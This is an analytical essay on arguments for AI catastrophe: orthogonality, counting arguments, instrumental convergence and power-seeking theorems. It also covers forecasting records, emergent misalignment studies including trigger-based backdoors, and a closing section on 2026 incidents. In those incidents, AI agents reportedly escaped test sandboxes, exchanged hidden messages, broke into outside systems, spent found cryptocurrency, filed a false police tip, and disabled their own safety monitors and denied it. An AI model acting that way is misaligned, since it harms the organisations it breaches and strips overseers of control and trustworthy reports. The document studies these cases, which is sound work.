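People who warn of disaster therefore need an argument beyond unpredictability. Some argue that most goals a machine could have would be bad for people. Others argue that a machine would use dangerous means to pursue almost any goal. Still others argue that people should be careful with anything that might do permanent harm, even if the harm is unlikely.

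### Any level of intelligence with any goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. This claim, the orthogonality thesis, challenges the common assumption that a mind far cleverer than ours would also be kinder, or at least uninterested in ruining us. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals for an AI include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating more digits of pi, each as the AI's only goal.

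Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could have any amount of that skill and use it all to count grains of sand. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could lack the faculty needed for that understanding and still be superb at planning.

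There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is persuasive, but it only concerns what is possible. Dentists can have any hair colour, but we can't infer from that how many have red hair. Similarly, the thesis removes one reason to assume a superintelligence would be safe, but it doesn't show that one is likely to be dangerous. Bostrom himself says it does not show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

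He added that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That is a reasonable guess if programmers must write the goal by hand, because a few lines of code can define pi, while philosophers still disagree about welfare. The guess is much less certain for a model that first learns from a vast amount of human writing, which contains many opinions about welfare and very little that treats calculating pi as important.

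### Counting the goals

Some writers use a counting argument to claim that catastrophe is probable and not just possible. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, sets out the usual version before criticising it. On this version, a superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless training selects strongly for those goals, the superintelligence will probably have one of the others.

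Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false. They were addressing one specific fear, that training will produce schemers, AIs that behave well only until they can escape and seize power. Their counterexample is a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to get those 992 right and answer the rest in any way has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways fail on nearly every new pair. By the counting argument, the network should have failed on new pairs too, but it learned to add.

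Some networks fit their training examples but fail on new ones, and training could in principle find them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks. These networks scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Many had parameters close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 per cent. Normal training reached the good network instead of the bad ones nearby, so its result was not a random draw from the networks that fit the training examples.

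Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility an equal chance unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle works for dice because people make them to land on each side equally often, but nobody makes neural networks so that every outcome is equally likely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

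The best reply, which several readers made in the discussion of the essay, is that Belrose and Pope counted complete tables of questions and answers when they should have counted the settings of a network. Training searches among those settings, and many different settings can produce the same table. Suppose a network amounts to a program of 20,000 bits. Storing the 992 answers as a list takes about 14,000 bits, which leaves 6,000 free and allows 2^6,000 such programs. If the rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, 19,000 are free, and 2^19,000 programs use the rule. By this count, nearly every program that fits the training examples has learned to add.

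So counting programs gives the right answer about addition. Applied to goals, the same method gives the most weight to those that are simplest to specify, and human welfare may well not be one of them. But nobody knows which goals are simple for a neural network, so the corrected count is also a poor guide to what goals an AI would have.

An experiment from the same discussion gives some support to both sides. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. The researchers fixed the problem by putting the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training games. Countless stranger goals would also have fitted those games, and the AI picked up none of them.

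Pessimists answer that a superintelligence, unlike a program playing a simple game, would know it was in training. It could then have almost any goal and still do well, because good behaviour would keep its makers from correcting it. As a result, training would no longer favour good goals over bad ones. This explains how a bad goal could survive training, but not where it came from.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained AI has the kind of goal the counting argument assumes, a separate part of the system that could have any content. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through enough plans, it would find ones that fool the second program, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing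 lawyers. This is a good reason to expect some failures to be silly instead of cunning. It is less reassuring about systems that developers train to achieve results over weeks of work, because a silly plan would not achieve them.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to make the difficulty more general. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a straight line drawn at random across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if we join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer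 until someone picks a method. Similarly, "a random superintelligence" is undefined until someone specifies how it is chosen.

In the comments, the essay's author pointed out that evolution produces animals with legs all the time, even though hardly any of the possible DNA for something as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs. Most of it would produce blobs of brain. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that produces safe AI as reliably as evolution produces legs, where "safe" means that the AI won't kill people, but still accepts counting arguments as weak evidence. That seems right, since the counting argument shows that good goals need an explanation, and training might provide one.

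A wrong goal also need not be catastrophic. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI would be misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To threaten civilisation, it would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or so much about something else that their loss hardly counted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has described an AI that is supposed to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive several tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

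The answer shows that the model knows people do not want tumours, but not that it cares. A superintelligence might know exactly what people want and be indifferent to it, according to the orthogonality thesis. But Russell's machine goes wrong because it follows its instructions too literally, and Thorstad makes a good case that machines which learn from human language are less likely to fail in that way.

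### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an argument for danger that doesn't depend on knowing a machine's goal. Omohundro (2008) considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that, unless its makers took special care, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would need no fear or malice to do this, because it can't play chess while it is off and would play better with more computing power.

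In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) compared such a robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He thought rules would not restrain it for long. For example, if its makers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the forbidden computations, because it would treat the aversion as one more problem to solve.

Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro had called these "drives", but Bostrom found the word misleading because people can do something for its usefulness without having a drive to do it, as when they fill in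 tax returns to stay out of trouble.

Even a modest goal might lead to unlimited demand for resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32, because each check makes it slightly more certain. People could threaten such a machine, and they are made of matter it could use. But this reason to harm people depends on the machine having no other goal that using extra resources would interfere with, and on it pursuing every gain in certainty, however small, instead of stopping at, say, 99.9 per cent.

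### What Turner and colleagues proved

Some AI researchers suspected that this line of thought projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using a standard model called a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent is always in one of a finite number of states. Each action takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance, and each state gives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. They asked what optimal policies tend to have in common when the rewards are not specified.

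A very small example shows how the result works. A robot can accept shutdown, which leaves it in the state Off for ever, or it can stay on and then settle for ever in room A or room B. It wants the highest average reward in the long run. Suppose these three states pay 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Off pays | Room A pays | Room B pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
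| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. With 99 rooms instead of two, it would be best in 99 per cent of cases.

If Off has the highest reward in an order, swapping the rewards of Off and room A gives an order in which staying on is best. Each order in which shutdown is best therefore has its own partner in which staying on is best, so shutdown can never be best in a majority of orders.

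This swap is the symmetry that the theorems require. They apply when relabelling some states would fit the options after one action inside the larger set of options after another, and the agent has no other way to reach either set. "Most" then means that, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the action with more options as favour the other.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

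POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. R(s) is the reward for the present state, V* is the most the agent could collect from there on, and E is the average over all the rewards the states might give. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The point where the robot can still choose between two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

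Turner and colleagues' result is not true by definition. They describe an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of goals. For most goals, the extra options are a detour. But in many environments the incentive to seek power is strong. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid the ghosts, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's score, because staying alive leaves the player thousands of possible futures instead of one.

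None of this transfers directly to trained models. The theorems concern perfectly optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal and the agent can't observe everything in most real tasks. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. In practice, developers also use reward to adjust a network, and the resulting network may not be trying to get reward at all.

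Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), deals with part of this by extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. The larger problem is that when the theorems refer to "most" rewards, they count rearrangements of rewards as if each were equally relevant, but developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this too, and answer that it may still be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but they did not prove it.

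### From useful to catastrophic

To show how much depends on the count, Thorstad replaces Off with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless states. Suppose the robot in the example above can choose between two rooms and a Dreamland with ten states. Ten of the twelve places where it could settle are in Dreamland, so most ways of assigning rewards favour entering Dreamland. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

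Presumably a clever agent would see that all the dreams are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but he points out that it abandons the argument from counting states, because if ten dreams are worth no more than one, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. Someone who believes in instrumental convergence could say that an agent with a goal in the outside world would find both Dreamland and shutdown useless. That is convincing, but it relies on the assumption that the agent has such a goal.

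Thorstad's main objection is that proponents move from the claim that power is useful for most goals to the much stronger claim that most agents would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Agents may not seek power just because it is useful, and those that do may not seek that much. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Power in Turner's sense is only the ability to get what one wants, and an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Turner and colleagues concede that they do not yet understand when a power-seeking agent would take power away from others.

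Omohundro's robot robs the bank because its only goal is chess. Instrumental convergence explains why a machine like that would be dangerous even though its goal sounds harmless. Anyone who relies on this argument still needs to explain why developers would end up with a machine whose goals are so narrow.

### Predicting the aims without the moves

Supporting a warning about unpredictable machines with a prediction of their behaviour may seem odd. Musk said it was very hard to know what would follow superintelligence, while Omohundro and Bostrom are fairly sure that it would resist being switched off and gather resources.

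The two views are compatible, because Vinge's principle only rules out predicting exact moves. Bostrom likewise thinks people can predict that a superintelligence will pursue these intermediate aims, but not which actions it will take, since it may find plans that would never occur to them. He expects predictions about these aims to work better for more intelligent agents, because such agents are more likely to notice what would help them.

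However, the danger in this argument comes from the prediction that the machine would resist shutdown. People wouldn't know how it would resist, which makes the danger harder to prevent. Anyone who took Musk's black hole comparison literally, and held that nobody can know anything about what lies beyond the singularity, would also have to give up instrumental convergence.

### When a mistake is permanent

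The argument from precaution depends least on knowledge of the machine. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that launching a new technology now will go badly, and that waiting a few years would mean losing 5 units of benefit. If people could repair the damage at a total loss of 10 units, the expected loss from launching would be 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units, so launching would be better than waiting. If the damage were permanent and amounted to 1,000 units, the same 2 per cent chance would give an expected loss of 20 units, four times the loss from waiting. Uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting if people can use the time to learn how large the danger is, since they can still launch later but cannot undo a permanent mistake.

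This calculation assumes that waiting removes all of the danger. If waiting removes only a tenth of it, it saves 2 units and still loses 5. Waiting has to remove at least a quarter of the danger to be worthwhile, and someone who says that a superintelligence is completely unpredictable has little basis for judging whether waiting would do that.

A more common objection is that this reasoning would justify fear of anything unknown. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion units is an expected loss of 1,000 units, and hardly anyone can rule out a one-in-a-billion chance that a new vaccine or telescope will end the human race. The same reasoning can also support building a superintelligence, since it might stop a pandemic that would otherwise end civilisation. Refusing to build one could therefore also be a permanent mistake.

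Precaution therefore needs a specific reason to worry about this technology more than others. In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader drew a comparison with a mole. Someone whose mole is growing and has blurred edges should have it checked, although it may well be harmless, because such moles are more often cancerous than others, and not merely because they don't know what it is. If the arguments about goals and means play the same role for AI, they need only show that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to make the precaution worthwhile, even if catastrophe is unlikely.

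It also matters whether the mistake would be permanent. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone from the time after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but need them to work on the first try in the second. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that there is no reason to expect such a sharp line. They compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and fix them. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

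If AI improved slowly, people would have many chances to learn from faults that show early, as they did with cars and aircraft. But slow progress would not deal with a fault that shows only once an AI has a real chance of winning against humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising captive dragons, which would roast their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer.

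### Whether anything could count against the warning

Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, have a broader complaint about the book. They say its theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none that anyone could test on earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

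They also say that neither man foresaw how easy it would be to make AI with today's command of language friendly, and that both have since said their theory was always compatible with this. They call the method closer to theology than science.

The biscuit comparison is imperfect because people know a great deal about colleagues, almost none of whom are poisoners, while nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. A good record is also weaker evidence about someone who knows they are being watched and wants to pass the test. But if a hostile AI is less likely to behave in a friendly way than a well-meaning one, seeing a lot of friendly behaviour should still make people somewhat less worried.

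Yudkowsky and Soares answer more generally in the book that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. If the same is true of superintelligence, it is unfair to demand the steps by which it would kill everyone, or to treat their absence as a sign that the theory is empty.

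It can be reasonable to forecast an outcome without forecasting the path to it, as when a chess player expects to lose to a program without foreseeing its moves. But people are confident that ice will melt and that chess programs will win because they have seen both happen many times, and nobody has seen a superintelligence act. A forecast of what one would bring about therefore has to rest on the arguments about goals and means.

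Those arguments have testable consequences for weaker systems. If instrumental convergence is right, AI agents that pursue a goal over a long period should sometimes resist shutdown or gain access they were never meant to have, even though nobody trained them to. They should do so more often as they become better at planning, unless their makers prevent it. If agents became far more capable and such behaviour became rarer without any special effort to prevent it, that would be evidence against the theory. Someone could reply that the agents had learned to hide the behaviour. To avoid the charge Barnett and colleagues make, that person would have to say in advance what an inspection of the agents would find if they were hiding it, and what it would find if they were not.

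## How well people have predicted the AI systems built so far

Nobody can test premises 3 and 4 on a superintelligence, but people have made predictions about weaker AI systems for years, and the outcomes of many are now known. Forecasters try to predict when AI will gain an ability, such as winning a mathematics medal. Researchers try to predict what dispositions a kind of training will produce, such as dishonesty. Engineers need to predict what a system will do in a given case, such as when it can't finish a task and notices a way around the rules. Being good at one of these kinds of prediction doesn't guarantee being good at the others.

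### Smooth curves and sudden skills

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and developers measure its error with a number called the loss. The loss falls very regularly as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11 per cent, as long as the model and its training data grew in step. A developer can therefore train some small models and use their results to predict the loss of a much larger one before training it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss this way, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

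Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that particular skills can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, so the loss does not show what a larger model will be able to do. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher did little better than guessing on a broad exam at every size below 6 billion parameters, but scored 60 per cent at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared the loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. They found the combination awkward, because the predictable fall in loss encourages companies to invest in products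 whose behaviour is hard to foresee.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called these jumps emergent abilities. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported cases appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

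Addition shows how this could happen. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to a p of 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The small models seem unable to add when scored on whole answers, but they already get more digits right than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and they are improving.

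Later work partly supported both sides. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tests on which models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto predicted several supposedly emergent skills by fitting S-shaped curves to weaker models' results. So people can often predict a jump if they know which skill to measure and measure it finely enough.

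For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A ten-step break-in works only if every step works. A model that manages each step half the time will succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and one that manages each step nine times in ten will succeed about once in three. Evaluators could see the danger coming by measuring the separate steps, but not by counting only successful break-ins. Some skills also go unmeasured because nobody thinks to look for them. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

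### Forecasts and what happened

The year in which an ability arrives is harder to predict than a score, because it also depends on how much companies spend and what they invent. In 2022 a tournament about threats to humanity brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that events have since settled. Four of these concerned AI test results, and the participants gave the actual outcomes these probabilities:

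| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (a broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The gold medal surprised the superforecasters by about 5.4 bits on the measure Yampolskiy suggested, which is more than one of Deep Blue's moves surprises someone who knows only the rules of chess.

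These four mistakes were hardly independent, since they all involved the same general progress in language models. But the forecasters also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Musk used much the same rule when he extrapolated from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The rule is crude, but it would have predicted AI progress better than the experts' cautious forecasts did.

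AI then advanced in mathematics faster than almost anyone had expected. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, told Epoch AI in an interview that the models could handle problems at about contest level. Alberto writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this judgement was obsolete by May. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

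In August OpenAI's next model solved ten major open maths problems. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said the company had tried others without success: "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A month later an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October the company announced solutions to at least 372 more problems, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. One of these results brought mathematicians much closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude did in November.

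Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the October results included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, by one ranking. The problems ranged from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, and experts had failed to solve some of them for decades. The solutions took OpenAI little effort. It gave the model much the same prompt for most of the problems, and each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average.

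A few forecasts about AI and unsolved maths problems came close. When Epoch AI launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a test made of unsolved problems, it wrote that AI would probably solve some of them soon. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science in 2025 (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) that within the next few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and solve many, including a few high-profile ones. OpenAI's agents nearly did this about a year later, solving 372 of some 4,000 problems. Tao was right about what would happen, though it happened perhaps sooner than he expected. OpenAI has not published the problems its agents failed to solve, so it is hard to tell whether anyone could have predicted which ones they would solve.

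Errors in predicting when AI systems will arrive are separate from premise 3, which concerns what a system does once it exists. They mainly weaken the case of anyone who relies on having decades to prepare. A good record of predicting AI progress also doesn't settle who is right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions that had already been resolved and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

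### Dispositions nobody trained for

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered by chance that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, describes how they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. None of the data mentioned politics, violence or the future of AI.

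The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when one of them requested three philosophical thoughts, the model answered that "Humans should be enslaved by AI". Such models also praised Nazis and encouraged users to take overdoses. The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6 per cent of the time on a larger set that the researchers had chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, though usually less often.

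The controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the code implied an assistant who would secretly harm the user, and the model became more like that assistant in other ways. Evans still admitted that "We cannot fully explain it".

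In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that these models behaved normally without the trigger and were strongly misaligned with it. This version is more worrying because a tester who did not know the trigger would have passed the models.

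Betley and colleagues tested whether anyone had foreseen the effect. Before publishing, they showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones among them, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Because these ratings were collected before publication, they are better evidence than most accounts of surprise. People who already know a result often believe they had expected it.

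The effect does not depend on good behaviour that can flip into its opposite, as in Musk's "Waluigi" worry. In a talk about the work, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans described a test of that idea on base models, which have not yet had the extra training that makes a chatbot polite. They showed the effect too, and more strongly.

Follow-up studies have made the effect look more common and less mysterious. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained three models on narrow medical, financial and sports data, and the models gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of test questions outside those fields. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (April 2026), a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining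 numbers could still become misaligned, though no person reading them would have guessed they could have this effect.

Other researchers doubt that malice in the training data contributes much to misalignment. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on harmless but odd data about aesthetic or scatological preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent respectively counted as misaligned, while another group had reported 4 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. Almost any strange training may make a model behave worse, or the usual test, in which another AI model scores the answers, may wrongly count some odd answers as malicious. Both explanations are probably partly right, but it is hard to explain rates near 30 per cent by scoring errors.

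In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the most important follow-up for premise 3, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow training. From those recordings they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers to each question would be after the training. The effect that astonished specialists in 2025 was partly predictable sixteen months later, to people who knew what to look for and could examine the model's internal activity. Nobody has shown that the same method would reveal a kind of misalignment that researchers have not yet discovered.

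### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some got stuck, found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

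OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing earlier, but it misread the evidence. The first stray message dates from 12 May, and one team saw messages and forbidden internet use in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Engineers rebuilt it and restarted the tests without understanding what the messages meant, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange them. OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion.

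OpenAI had not predicted the agents' behaviour, but could explain much of it afterwards. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Training had also reinforced cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat again. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly reasoned that the grading program, which was fairly simple, would also check how they had got it. They therefore spent days on an intrusion that could not improve their scores.

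OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same but then decided otherwise, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. The newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

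Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgement is fair for a model that believed its instructions, but less fair for Opus 4.7. The company hopes the newest model's better behaviour reflects a trend, but rightly adds that three incidents are too few to establish one.

Claude went out of bounds in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a forecast that it would stay within bounds would have been right almost every time. Brcic and Yampolskiy asked how much predictability is enough. That level of predictability was not enough here, because Claude could break into a company in a single run.

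Many other cases came to light in the following months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports a fourth Anthropic case, which the first search had missed because the company relied on AI to do the searching. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) covers a later batch. The companies were often slow to find out:

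| What happened | When | When the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test | January | August |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | April at the earliest | 24 July |
| OpenAI agents exchanged forbidden messages, then broke into Hugging Face | From 12 May | 19 to 20 July, after earlier signs |
| An OpenAI model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found | 26 June | September |
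| A Claude model sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder | 18 July | Late September |

The Philadelphia police, who received the false tip, called the delay "unacceptable". In another case, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had hardly changed in a decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by the start of October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was working through about 50 petabytes of data.

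Some of the agents wrote down doubts before they acted. The model that spent the cryptocurrency first wrote that it might not have permission, then that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another questioned in writing whether bypassing a government website's restrictions was ethical, then downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Someone reading these notes as they were written might have stopped the agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation. But agents can also interfere with monitoring. On 3 October, one switched off safety alerts while repairing a testing system, and three days later another removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for these cases, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

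Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop (definition quoted in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Omohundro expected this behaviour of his chess robot. As instrumental convergence predicts, some of the agents in the Hugging Face case stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords because these might be useful to the group.

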